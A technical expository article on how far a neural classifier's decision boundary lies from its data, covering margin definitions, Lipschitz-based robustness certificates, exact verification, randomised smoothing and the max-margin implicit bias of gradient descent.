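# How far a neural classifier's decision boundary stays from its data: margin lower bounds and adversarial robustness

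## Decision boundaries, margins and the support of the data

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. When there are two classes, +1 and −1, a neural classifier computes a real number f(x) from the input x and predicts the sign of f(x). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. If f is continuous, f(x) = 0 at every input on the boundary. For example, if f(x) = x₁ − 3, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x, the boundary consists of all inputs with x₁ = 3.

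The distance from an input to the boundary matters because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to alter the prediction. In the example just given, an input with x₁ = 3.1 changes class when x₁ falls by slightly more than 0.1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of the problem to two groups. Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by altering their inputs. Szegedy and co-workers independently found that deep image classifiers make errors on altered images that a person cannot tell from the originals. Such perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely produces one unless it is large, so a classifier can do well on noisy inputs even when its boundary passes very close to them.

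The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.01 gives a perturbation with l-infinity norm 0.01 and l2 norm 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. In d dimensions, a vector's l-infinity norm is at least its l2 norm divided by √d, so a guarantee in one norm can look much weaker in the other.

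Much of the theory concerns two-layer ReLU networks. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z). Each hidden neuron j computes max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and the network adds up the results with output weights vⱼ. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a very small case, with one input coordinate, two neurons and two training points, −1 (class −1) and 1 (class +1). Training drives their network towards a multiple of

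f(x) = max(0, 0.5x + 0.5) − max(0, −0.5x + 0.5),

which equals x between −1 and 1 and has its boundary at 0.

A network is overparametrised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. A thousand such neurons on a one-dimensional input have 3,000 parameters, far more than two training points require. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly but put the boundary in different places, and the training algorithm determines which setting the network ends up with. Researchers call the algorithm's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others its implicit bias.

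### Input margin, output margin and normalised margin

The word "margin" has several meanings in this literature. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) groups earlier work by whether "margin" means the gap between class outputs, the distance to the boundary in the input space, or the distance to the boundary in a hidden layer's representation. Robustness concerns distance in the input space, while theorems about training mostly concern the gap between outputs, rescaled by the size of the weights.

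The input margin of a correctly classified point is the distance from it to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, or equivalently the largest radius within which the prediction holds. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* and note that the literature also calls the margin the robust radius. Nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks in general. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the boundary is no farther away than the altered input.

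The input margin of a dataset is the smallest input margin among its points. This minimum is the right measure for a guarantee that must hold everywhere, but it is a poor guide to the margin of a typical point. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The minimum input margin rose during training while the average fell, because the boundary moved closer to most images.

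The output margin of a point x with label y is y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. With more than two classes, it is the gap between the top two scores. Some papers, including *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), instead subtract the highest other score from the true class's score, which makes the margin negative for misclassified points.

The normalised margin corrects the output margin for the scale of the weights. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Two-layer ReLU networks of the form above are homogeneous of order 2 when all their weights count as parameters. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) defines the normalised margin as the smallest output margin on the training set divided by the L-th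 power of the norm of the weights. For order 2, this divisor is the sum of the squared weights.

The two-neuron network shows how these quantities can differ. Smorodinsky and colleagues fix its output weights at 1 and −1. If these are counted as parameters, the network has six weights, whose squares sum to 3. The last row of the table describes a different network, f(x) = max(0, 20x − 18) − max(0, 1), which also classifies both training points correctly. Its output stays at −1 until x = 0.9 and then rises steeply.

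| Network | Output margin | Sum of squared weights | Normalised margin | Boundary | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Output weights doubled | 2 | 9 | 2/9 | 0 | 1 |
| All weights doubled | 4 | 12 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Steep network | 1 | 727 | 1/727 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Doubling the output weights doubles the output margin but does not move the boundary. It also lowers the normalised margin, because the normalisation cancels a change of scale in all the weights together but not in one layer alone. The steep network has the same output margin as the original, but its input margin is twenty times smaller. Its normalised margin is also smaller, because a steep function needs large weights. This example has only two points on a line, so it is a poor test of whether a large normalised margin always means a distant boundary.

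Ngnawé and colleagues found that output and input margins still ranked images in much the same order in all but two of the robustly trained image classifiers they examined, with correlations of up to 0.86. This agreement is an empirical finding about those networks and does not follow from the definitions of the margins.

### The training points and the support

The training points are a finite sample from some probability distribution. The support of that distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all its probability, and future inputs will fall within it. A network can have a large input margin at every training point and still have a boundary that passes through the support between them.

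Suppose in the example above the inputs of class −1 are spread evenly from −1 to −0.5, and those of class +1 from 0.5 to 1. The original network classifies all of them correctly, and its boundary at 0 lies at distance 1 from the training points but only 0.5 from the support. The steep network also fits both training points, but it misclassifies every input from 0.5 up to 0.95, which is nine tenths of class +1. Since the training points belong to the support with probability one, a boundary can never be farther from the support than from the training points.

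### When the distance is positive

If a network makes no mistakes, its decision boundary often lies at a positive distance from the support. This is true whenever the support K is compact (closed and bounded), the network f is continuous, and y·f(x) > 0 at every point x of K with label y, meaning that f makes no error on K and is never zero there.

To prove this, let Z be the set of inputs where f is zero. Z contains the decision boundary, and it is closed because f is continuous. If Z is empty, there is no boundary and nothing to prove. Otherwise the distance from x to Z is a continuous function of x, so it attains its minimum on the compact set K at some point x₀. If that minimum were zero, x₀ would belong to Z, because Z is closed. But f(x₀) is not zero, so the minimum is positive.

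This argument uses nothing specific to neural networks, training or margins, and it gives no number for the distance. With the two intervals above, a network whose boundary is a billionth below 0.5 meets every condition. The argument also applies to only one network at a time, so networks trained on larger and larger samples could each have a positive distance while those distances shrink towards zero.

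This affects how one should read a theorem such as that of Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*. They consider two classes with compact supports a positive distance apart and a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained with the square loss. Under further assumptions, they prove that with high probability the network makes no errors and its boundary stays at least a constant C > 0 from the whole support. For one error-free network, positivity alone would be no news. What their theorem adds is that training reaches zero error on the whole support, and that the same C serves for every sample size. They give no value for C. (They remark that the result also yields l-infinity robustness. It does, but the inequality printed there has the factor √d where 1/√d belongs, so the guaranteed l-infinity distance is C/√d.)

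The compactness argument needs each of its assumptions, and continuity is the easiest to overlook. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example with a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into cells and takes a majority vote of the training points in each. One class fills the interval from 0 to 0.25 and the other the interval from 0.5 to 1. The cell between 0.25 and 0.5 never receives a training point, and the classifier assigns it to the upper class by default. With enough data the classifier makes no errors, but its boundary touches the lower class at 0.25. For a fifth of all inputs, a perturbation of at most 0.1 changes the prediction. ReLU networks cannot fail in this way because they are continuous.

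Distance from the decision boundary is useful only where the prediction is correct. For example, a classifier that always predicts +1 has no boundary, so no perturbation can change its predictions, but it is wrong on every input of class −1.

The remaining conditions can fail because of the data, whatever the network. Suppose the supports of the two classes touch, with class −1 spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0 and class +1 over the interval from 0 to 1. A continuous f that is correct on both sides must be zero at 0, which belongs to the support. The classifier is right with probability one, but its decision boundary is at distance zero from the support. Statisticians have a weaker condition for such cases. *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions* (2025) restricts how much probability lies within ε of the boundary, with a "margin exponent"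 for how fast that amount vanishes as ε shrinks. In this example, this probability is ε.

The decision boundary also has to meet the support when the support is connected (all in one piece) and contains both classes, because a continuous f that is positive at one point of a connected set and negative at another is zero somewhere in it. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same argument to the predictions. A prediction that varied continuously and took two values on a cube of inputs would split the cube into disjoint open sets, which is impossible because the cube is connected. If pictures of cats shaded into pictures of dogs through intermediate pictures that all belonged to the support, no classifier could keep its boundary away from the data. Whether real image classes are like this is an empirical question. *A Closer Look at Accuracy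 vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found clear gaps between the classes in standard image datasets, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

Unbounded data can also reduce the margin to zero. A Gaussian distribution has positive density everywhere, so if each class is Gaussian, each has the whole space as its support and any boundary runs through both. Adding Gaussian noise to bounded data has the same effect, as Hu and colleagues note. The margin can be zero even when the classes' supports are disjoint. For example, in the part of the plane where x > 1, let one class fill the region y ≥ 1/x and the other the region y ≤ 0. The curve y = 1/(2x) separates them without error, but its distance to the lower class approaches zero as x grows.

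With Gaussian data, a classifier can still be robust with high probability. Take two spherical Gaussians whose centres are six standard deviations apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. About 99.9% of inputs fall on the correct side, and about 97.7% are on the correct side and at least one standard deviation from the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a classifier is correct and robust at radius ε except with probability δ, then at least one class must be concentrated, with all but a fraction δ of its probability in a set of exponentially small volume.

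For separated classes with bounded supports, the main questions are how far the decision boundary lies from the data and whether the network classifies the whole support correctly. If it does, there is little reason to ask whether the distance is positive.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Results about distance from the boundary fall into three kinds.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a trained network's prediction on a given input. Brau and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the input's distance to the boundary. A common way to obtain one is to divide the gap between the top two scores by a bound on how fast the scores can change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes certification from adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs and may make it robust without proving anything about it. Brau and colleagues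 stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody has a method to prove it, while a linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance to its boundary, which may be tiny. They also note that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

A theorem about training uses assumptions about the data, the kind of network and the training method to give a lower or upper bound on how far the boundary will be from the data after training. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, as do Min and Vidal (2025) in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. Min and Vidal prove that, for a certain mixture of Gaussians, ordinary training without adversarial examples finds a classifier as robust as any could be. Their network uses a polynomial version of ReLU, and they train it by gradient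 flow, the limit of gradient descent as its steps become infinitely small.

Yang and colleagues prove that if every point of one class is at least 2r from every point of the other, some classifier has a decision boundary at least r from the data. They define f(x) as the distance from x to the −1 class minus the distance from x to the +1 class, divided by 2r, and classify x by the sign of f(x). If a point of class +1 moves by less than r, it is still within r of its own class and more than r from the other, so f stays positive. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and constructing it requires the full support of both classes, which no training algorithm has.

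Training can produce a network that is much less robust than the best one available. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider training points in d dimensions at distance √d from the origin, no two of them pointing in nearly the same direction. They construct a two-layer ReLU network that classifies every point correctly and whose boundary is at a distance proportional to √d from each. They also prove that, if the training set is small enough and reasonably balanced between the classes, gradient flow that drives the loss to zero ends with a network that much smaller perturbations can fool. Proving that a robust classifier exists therefore does not establish that a trained network is robust, unless training is also shown to find that classifier.

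### From margin maximisation to robustness

People often expect training to find it because they believe that margin-maximising training also makes networks resilient to adversarial perturbations, an idea that Smorodinsky and colleagues describe as "widely hypothesized". As an argument about the whole support, this idea has four premises.

1. Training maximises a margin.
2. A large margin in that sense implies a large input margin at the training points.
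3. A large distance at the training points carries over to the support.
4. More parameters help.

The first two come from linear classifiers, where they amount to the same fact. If f(x) = w·x, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. If every training point must have an output margin of at least 1, then every training point is at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and the shortest w that meets this requirement gives the largest input margin. When a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this w.

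For networks, the corresponding task is the max-margin problem in parameter space, which is to find the weights of smallest norm that give every training point an output margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow on a homogeneous network, once it has fitted the training data, heads towards a KKT point of this problem. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, but it may not be a global or even a local optimum. They also observed that the normalised margin, divided by a suitable Lipschitz constant (the largest rate at which a function's output can change with its input), is a lower bound on the l2 distance from a training point to the boundary. They therefore suggested that longer training may improve robustness. They were right to be cautious, because the norm of a network's weights is not the same as the steepness of its function. Vardi and colleagues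 write that the intuition from linear classifiers is misleading here, and that maximising the margin in parameter space can even harm robustness.

The third premise is a claim about generalisation. It requires new inputs to be both correctly classified and well away from the boundary, but Lyu and Li's theorem concerns only the training set.

The fourth premise is the least precise, because "help" can mean several things. More neurons make it easier to fit the data and let a network represent more functions, both smoother and more jagged ones. In the theorem of Hu and colleagues, greater width reduces one part of the probability that the guarantee fails, but width does not appear in the guaranteed distance C.

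## Bounding the distance to the boundary from a network's outputs and weights

The Lipschitz constant links the output margin to the input margin. In the l2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Take a correctly classified point x with label y, and let x′ be any point on the decision boundary. Since f(x′) = 0, the output margin y·f(x) equals |f(x) − f(x′)|, which is at most L‖x − x′‖. Dividing by L gives

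input margin at x ≥ y·f(x) / L.

For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖ and the bound equals the true distance. It is also exact for the two-neuron network of the previous section, whose slope never exceeds 1 and whose output margin is 1. For most networks nobody can calculate L, but any upper bound on L can replace it, which gives a smaller guaranteed distance.

With more than two classes, the network outputs a vector of scores, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that vector. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation with l2 norm below

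(gap between the top two scores) / (√2·L)

can change the prediction. The √2 is there because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise a rival score at the same time. For other norms the constant differs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, give it as 2^((p−1)/p) for the lp norm, which is 1 for l1 and approaches 2 for l-infinity, provided that L is measured in the same norm.

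Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. It replaces √2·L with the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it times ‖wₜ − wᵢ‖, where wₜ and wᵢ are the last-layer weights of the true class and a rival. This can tighten the bound when the weights of all classes share a large common component, which inflates L but never affects a prediction because it adds the same amount to every score.

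### From the weights to a distance

The inequality becomes useful for studying training once the size of the weights limits L. Consider a two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x). ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so moving x by δ changes the output of neuron j by at most ‖wⱼ‖‖δ‖. Adding up the neurons gives

L ≤ Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ ≤ Σⱼ (vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²)/2 = ‖θ‖²/2,

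where θ stands for all the weights together and the middle step uses ab ≤ (a² + b²)/2. If every training point has an output margin of at least 1, every training point is therefore at least 2/‖θ‖² from the boundary. In terms of the normalised margin, the input margin of the training set is at least twice as large.

The second premise is partly true, because a solution of the max-margin problem in parameter space has the smallest possible ‖θ‖ and therefore the largest guarantee of this form. But the guarantee is only a lower bound, and the true distance may be much larger.

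The networks in the earlier table show the difference. Their biases do not affect slopes, so counting them in ‖θ‖² lowers the guarantee but keeps it valid. For the original network, the guarantee is 2/3 and the true input margin is 1. For the steep network, the guarantee is 2/727, or about 0.003, and the true input margin is 0.05.

Some of this slack is easy to remove. Multiplying wⱼ by a positive number and dividing vⱼ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so one can always make |vⱼ| equal to ‖wⱼ‖, and then ab = (a² + b²)/2. Weights of smallest norm are always balanced this way. Summing over the neurons loosens the bound more, because it amounts to assuming that they are all active together and respond to the same direction. For example, max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x₁₀₀) has a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the sum of the |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ is 100.

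### What happens with depth

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, give a chain of bounds for deep networks. The tightest divides the score gap by the steepest slope inside the ball around x that just reaches the boundary. Looser ones use the steepest slope over the whole input region, then the product of the layers' spectral norms, and finally the product of their Frobenius norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (The printed theorem multiplies the gap by √2 where the proof needs a division by √2, so its bounds are too large by a factor of 2. The constant of Tsuzuku and colleagues is the right one.)

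In a fully connected ReLU network with k layers, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most (‖θ‖²/k)^(k/2), because a geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean. By the result above, the input margin of the training set is then at least k^(k/2) times the normalised margin, which gives the same factor of 2 as before when k = 2. Lyu and Li use the weaker statement that the distance is at least the normalised margin, and they state it for fully connected networks.

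That restriction matters because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many places in an image. A 3 by 3 filter whose entries are all 1/3 has a Frobenius norm of 1, but it turns a uniform image of brightness 1 into one of brightness 3. Tsuzuku and colleagues account for this with an extra factor that depends on how many times the layer uses each input.

A small example shows how the bounds weaken with depth. Let f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), and take the point (3, 1), where the output is 2. The nearest part of the boundary lies on the line x₁ = x₂, √2 away. The Lipschitz constant is also √2, so y·f(x)/L gives the distance exactly.

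A deeper network can compute the same function by passing the two numbers through more hidden layers. If every hidden matrix is the identity, each has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √2. Alternatively, odd layers can double the first number and halve the second, while even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers then restores the original numbers, but every hidden matrix has spectral norm 2.

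| Hidden layers | True distance | Identity layers, spectral bound | Identity layers, Frobenius bound | Alternating layers, spectral bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.044 | 0.0014 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.0014 | 0.0000013 |

The Frobenius column also gives the normalised margin's guarantee for the identity network. It shrinks by a factor of √2 with each layer because the layers are two neurons wide, and would shrink tenfold if they were 100 neurons wide. Spectral norms avoid this loss, but multiplying norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is never true in the alternating network.

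Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier with ordinary training. They compared the Lipschitz bound built up layer by layer, the steepest slopes they could find, and the perturbations found by an attack called DeepFool. The layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere. Using slopes near each image instead would have gained only another 13%, and a factor of 1.8 remained between that estimate and the attack. As a result, the median certified distance was 0.012, while the median successful attack had size 0.97. The factor of 40 may be somewhat too high, since a search can miss the steepest slope, but nearly all of the loss came from multiplying layers together.

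The gap is much smaller in networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. For standard pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues call numerical Lipschitz bounds vacuous.

### Why the inequality runs one way only

A large Lipschitz constant L makes the guaranteed distance small, but the boundary may still be far from the data, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the steep part may be far from a given point. The steep network f(x) = max(0, 20x − 18) − 1 has L = 20, so the inequality guarantees a distance of 0.05 for both training points, x = 1 and x = −1. The boundary is at x = 0.95, which is exactly 0.05 from x = 1 but 1.95 from x = −1.

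Steepness close to the data can also be harmless. A few extra ReLU neurons can pass the output of any network f through a function h that leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and has slope 1,000 outside that range. The new network h(f(x)) has the same sign as f(x) everywhere, so its decision boundary is the same. But if f was steepest where its output exceeded 1, the Lipschitz constant is now 1,000 times larger, and the guaranteed distance to the boundary for a point with output margin 1 is 1,000 times smaller.

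Because the normalised margin gives only a lower bound on the input margin, a small value is no evidence that a network is fragile. Showing that the boundary is close to a point requires finding a nearby input that the network classifies differently, or proving that one exists. A network can also have a larger normalised margin than another without having a larger input margin. An increase in the normalised margin during training guarantees robustness only if the resulting lower bound is large enough to be useful.

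### Tighter certificates from local slopes

After training, one can bound the distance from a particular input x to the boundary using only the network's behaviour near x. Suppose the slope of f is at most Lᵣ within distance r of x. If y·f(x) is greater than r·Lᵣ, the boundary is more than r away. For the steep network at x = −1, the slope is zero at all inputs below 0.9, so this local bound certifies a distance of 1.9, compared with 0.05 from the global constant.

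The bound on the slope must hold throughout the ball, because the slope at x alone does not guarantee any distance. In the example, the slope at x is zero, which would suggest that the boundary is infinitely far away. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that local Lipschitz constants can be computed exactly only for small networks. For larger ones, the CLEVER method samples slopes around the input and extrapolates from them to estimate the steepest. It scales well, but the distance it gives is an estimate and can exceed the true distance.

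Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, tested CLEVER on images close to the boundary of four classifiers. Its supposed lower bound was too high for between 32% and 67% of the images. The test was harsh, since it allowed 20 slope evaluations instead of the recommended 512,000, but it shows that a lower bound without a proof can exceed the true distance.

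Zhang and colleagues use local slopes to detect adversarial inputs. In the two-class case, if a perturbation of size ε carries x across the boundary to x′, the output margins at x and x′ add up to at most L·ε. An adversarial input must therefore have a small margin if the original had a large one. On an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their detectors rejected every successful attack within the allowed size. They could certify between 62% and 82% of these rejections. However, checking the condition for certification requires the original image, which a defender facing an altered one does not have.

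### Exact verification and bound propagation

For a ReLU network, one can in principle determine exactly whether a box around x (a ball in the l-infinity norm) contains a misclassified input. Each neuron is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can check whether the box contains a misclassified input that produces those states.

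Integer programming handles all the states together. Let a be the input to a neuron, z its output, and l < 0 < u lower and upper limits on a within the box. A variable s that must be 0 or 1 records the neuron's state, and four linear constraints reproduce ReLU:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·s, z ≤ a − l(1 − s).

The constraints force z = a if s = 1 and z = 0 if s = 0. The solver then minimizes the score gap over the box. A positive minimum proves that every input in the box gets the same class. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example. Repeating the search with boxes of different sizes gives the input margin in the l-infinity norm to any desired precision.

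The problem is hard because the number of combinations doubles with every neuron that can switch state within the box. Katz, Kochenderfer and co-workers showed that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as Brau and colleagues recount. No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, but particular instances may still be easy. If the box is small, most neurons keep the same state throughout and need no binary variable.

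Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It starts from a box of input ranges and computes, layer by layer, a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input a. A neuron whose input cannot change sign is linear within the box. For any other neuron, the method encloses the ReLU output z between two straight lines, with z = u(a − l)/(u − l) as the upper one. Combining the lines gives a linear lower bound on the score gap, which is easy to minimize over the box. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is certified. If not, the network may still be robust, because the lines may have been too loose. For the steep network at x = −1, the ranges alone certify every distance below 1.95, the true distance to the boundary.

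The leading tools combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, they split the problem, for instance into one case where a neuron is active and another where it is inactive, and compute tighter bounds for each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors and adds integer programming only for smaller networks. Errors in a tool's software can make a certificate wrong, and the competition deducted 150 points for each wrong answer, compared with the 10 it awarded for each correct one.

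It is hard to put a single limit on the size of network these tools can handle, because difficulty also depends on the size of the box. The 2025 benchmarks included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, and VGG-16, a photograph classifier with about 138 million weights. A large network's presence on the list does not mean that the tools can certify it at useful distances. The tools also differ a good deal. The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) include at least a dozen vision-transformer problems that only one entrant proved.

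### Estimating the distance with a bounded error

An attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, but usually no indication of how far that bound is from the true margin. For inputs near the boundary, the 2023 paper by Brau and colleagues bounds this error in the l2 norm. From x, their method follows a straight line in the direction in which f moves fastest towards zero, until it meets the boundary at distance t. The true distance d is therefore at most t. They prove that for every ρ between √2 and 2 there is some σ > 0 such that t is at most ρ·d whenever x is within σ of the boundary.

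This holds because, close to a smooth boundary, the gradient at x lies almost along the line to the nearest boundary point, and the boundary is almost flat. The theorem assumes that f is smooth, that the boundary is bounded, and that the gradient is nowhere zero on the boundary. A ReLU network is not smooth, so it is treated as an approximation to a smooth function.

This gives a certificate for any radius ε smaller than σ. If t is greater than ρ·ε, the boundary must be at least ε away, since otherwise x would be within σ of it and t could not be so large. However, nobody can compute σ for an arbitrary classifier. Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images, with ρ at about 1.46, and obtained 0.59 for a handwritten-digit classifier but only 0.13 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks then broke the resulting guarantee for a few images on two of the four datasets. The method still gives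 a quick estimate of the distance, needing one slope calculation and about 17 evaluations of the network for each class, but its error bound holds only within an unknown range.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it needs only the network's predictions. It builds a new classifier g from the trained classifier f. To classify an input x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the class that f predicts most often.

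Let p be the probability that f assigns the noisy input to the winning class. Moving x by δ cannot reduce this probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case arises when f gives the winning class everything on one side of a flat boundary and δ points straight at that boundary. The class keeps more than half the votes, and g's prediction stays the same, as long as

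‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified l2 distance is 1.16. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this guarantees a distance of only about 0.02 in the l-infinity norm.

Because p is estimated from samples, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the distance it can certify. With that probability set to 0.1%, 1,000 samples that all agree certify a distance of at most 2.5σ, and 100,000 certify at most 3.8σ. Zhang and colleagues report that smoothing usually takes hundreds to thousands of network evaluations per prediction, which is too slow for real-time use. They were still able to run it on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, to compare it with their own method.

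The certificate applies to g, and the boundary of f may be much closer. Suppose f misclassifies only a thin sliver of inputs whose closest point to x is 0.001 away. Noisy copies of x almost never land in the sliver, so the vote is nearly unanimous and g has a large certified distance at x, even though the input margin of f there is only 0.001.

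## The margin that gradient descent maximises

### Linear classifiers

Take a linear classifier f(x) = w·x and a training set that some w classifies without error. The logistic loss of a point, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), is positive however large the output margin is, so gradient descent can always lower it by making w longer. Length has no effect on the predictions, which depend only on the direction of w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps

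w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training point an output margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. The hard-margin support vector machine, an older method, computes the same ŵ directly. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

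This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. A point with a large output margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). If two points have output margins of 10 and 12, the first has e², or about 7, times the weight of the second. When w has doubled in length, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio is e⁴, or about 55. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the points with the smallest output margin, and w becomes a combination of these "support vectors" with non-negative coefficients. Soudry and colleagues note that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum margin. The square loss, which Hu and colleagues study, has no exponential tail either, so their theorem must rely on a different mechanism.

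The margin maximised here equals the input margin, but adding a bias term breaks this equality. If f(x) = w·x + b and gradient descent trains b as well, it minimises ‖w‖² + b², while the distance to the boundary depends only on ‖w‖. For example, with one point of class +1 at (2, 2) and one of class −1 at (2, 0), the best boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1, at distance 1 from both. Gradient descent instead tends to the tilted line −0.4x₁ + x₂ = 0.2, at distance 0.93, because the tilt allows a smaller |b|.

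### The theorem for homogeneous networks

The main result for networks combines work by Lyu and Li with Ji and Telgarsky's later paper, *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020). It holds under four conditions.

- The network is homogeneous of some order k. For a ReLU network without biases, k is the number of layers.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses do.
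- Training follows gradient flow.
- At some moment the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is correct. When the loss is a sum over points, the threshold is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss.

From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights θ grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

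Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. A set of weights θ is a KKT point if it meets the constraints and there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with λᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) > 1.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Where a ReLU input is exactly zero, the gradient does not exist, and any average of the gradients on the two sides can be used instead. For a linear classifier, ∇f(xᵢ) is xᵢ, so the equation expresses w as a combination of support vectors.

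The fourth condition excludes a large part of training, because the theorem applies only once the network already fits the data. The third is also restrictive, because Lyu and Li extend their result to gradient descent with finite steps only for networks that are twice differentiable in their weights, which excludes ReLU networks. Ji and Telgarsky showed that the direction of the weights converges. This does not hold for every smooth homogeneous function, since Lyu and Li constructed one on which the direction circles forever.

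### Why the normalised margin grows

The core of Lyu and Li's proof is short. Let qᵢ = yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) be the output margins, r = ‖θ‖, and E = Σ e^(−qᵢ) the training loss. They replace the smallest qᵢ with ln(1/E), which is never larger and falls short by at most ln N for N training points. This gives a smoothed normalised margin

m = ln(1/E) / r^k,

which approaches the true one as r grows.

Now split the movement of the weights into an outward part with speed r′ and a sideways part with speed s, which changes their direction. Homogeneity implies that θ·∇qᵢ = k·qᵢ, so

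r′ = (k/r) Σ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ ≥ (k/r)·E·ln(1/E).

Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared speed, so −E′ = r′² + s². The relative growth rate of m is therefore

m′/m = −E′ / (E·ln(1/E)) − k·r′/r ≥ k(r′² + s²)/(r·r′) − k·r′/r = k·s²/(r·r′).

The last expression is never negative, so once the data are fitted, the smoothed margin cannot fall, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. Since the smoothed margin is also bounded above, the direction must repeatedly almost stop changing. At those moments the weights nearly satisfy the KKT conditions.

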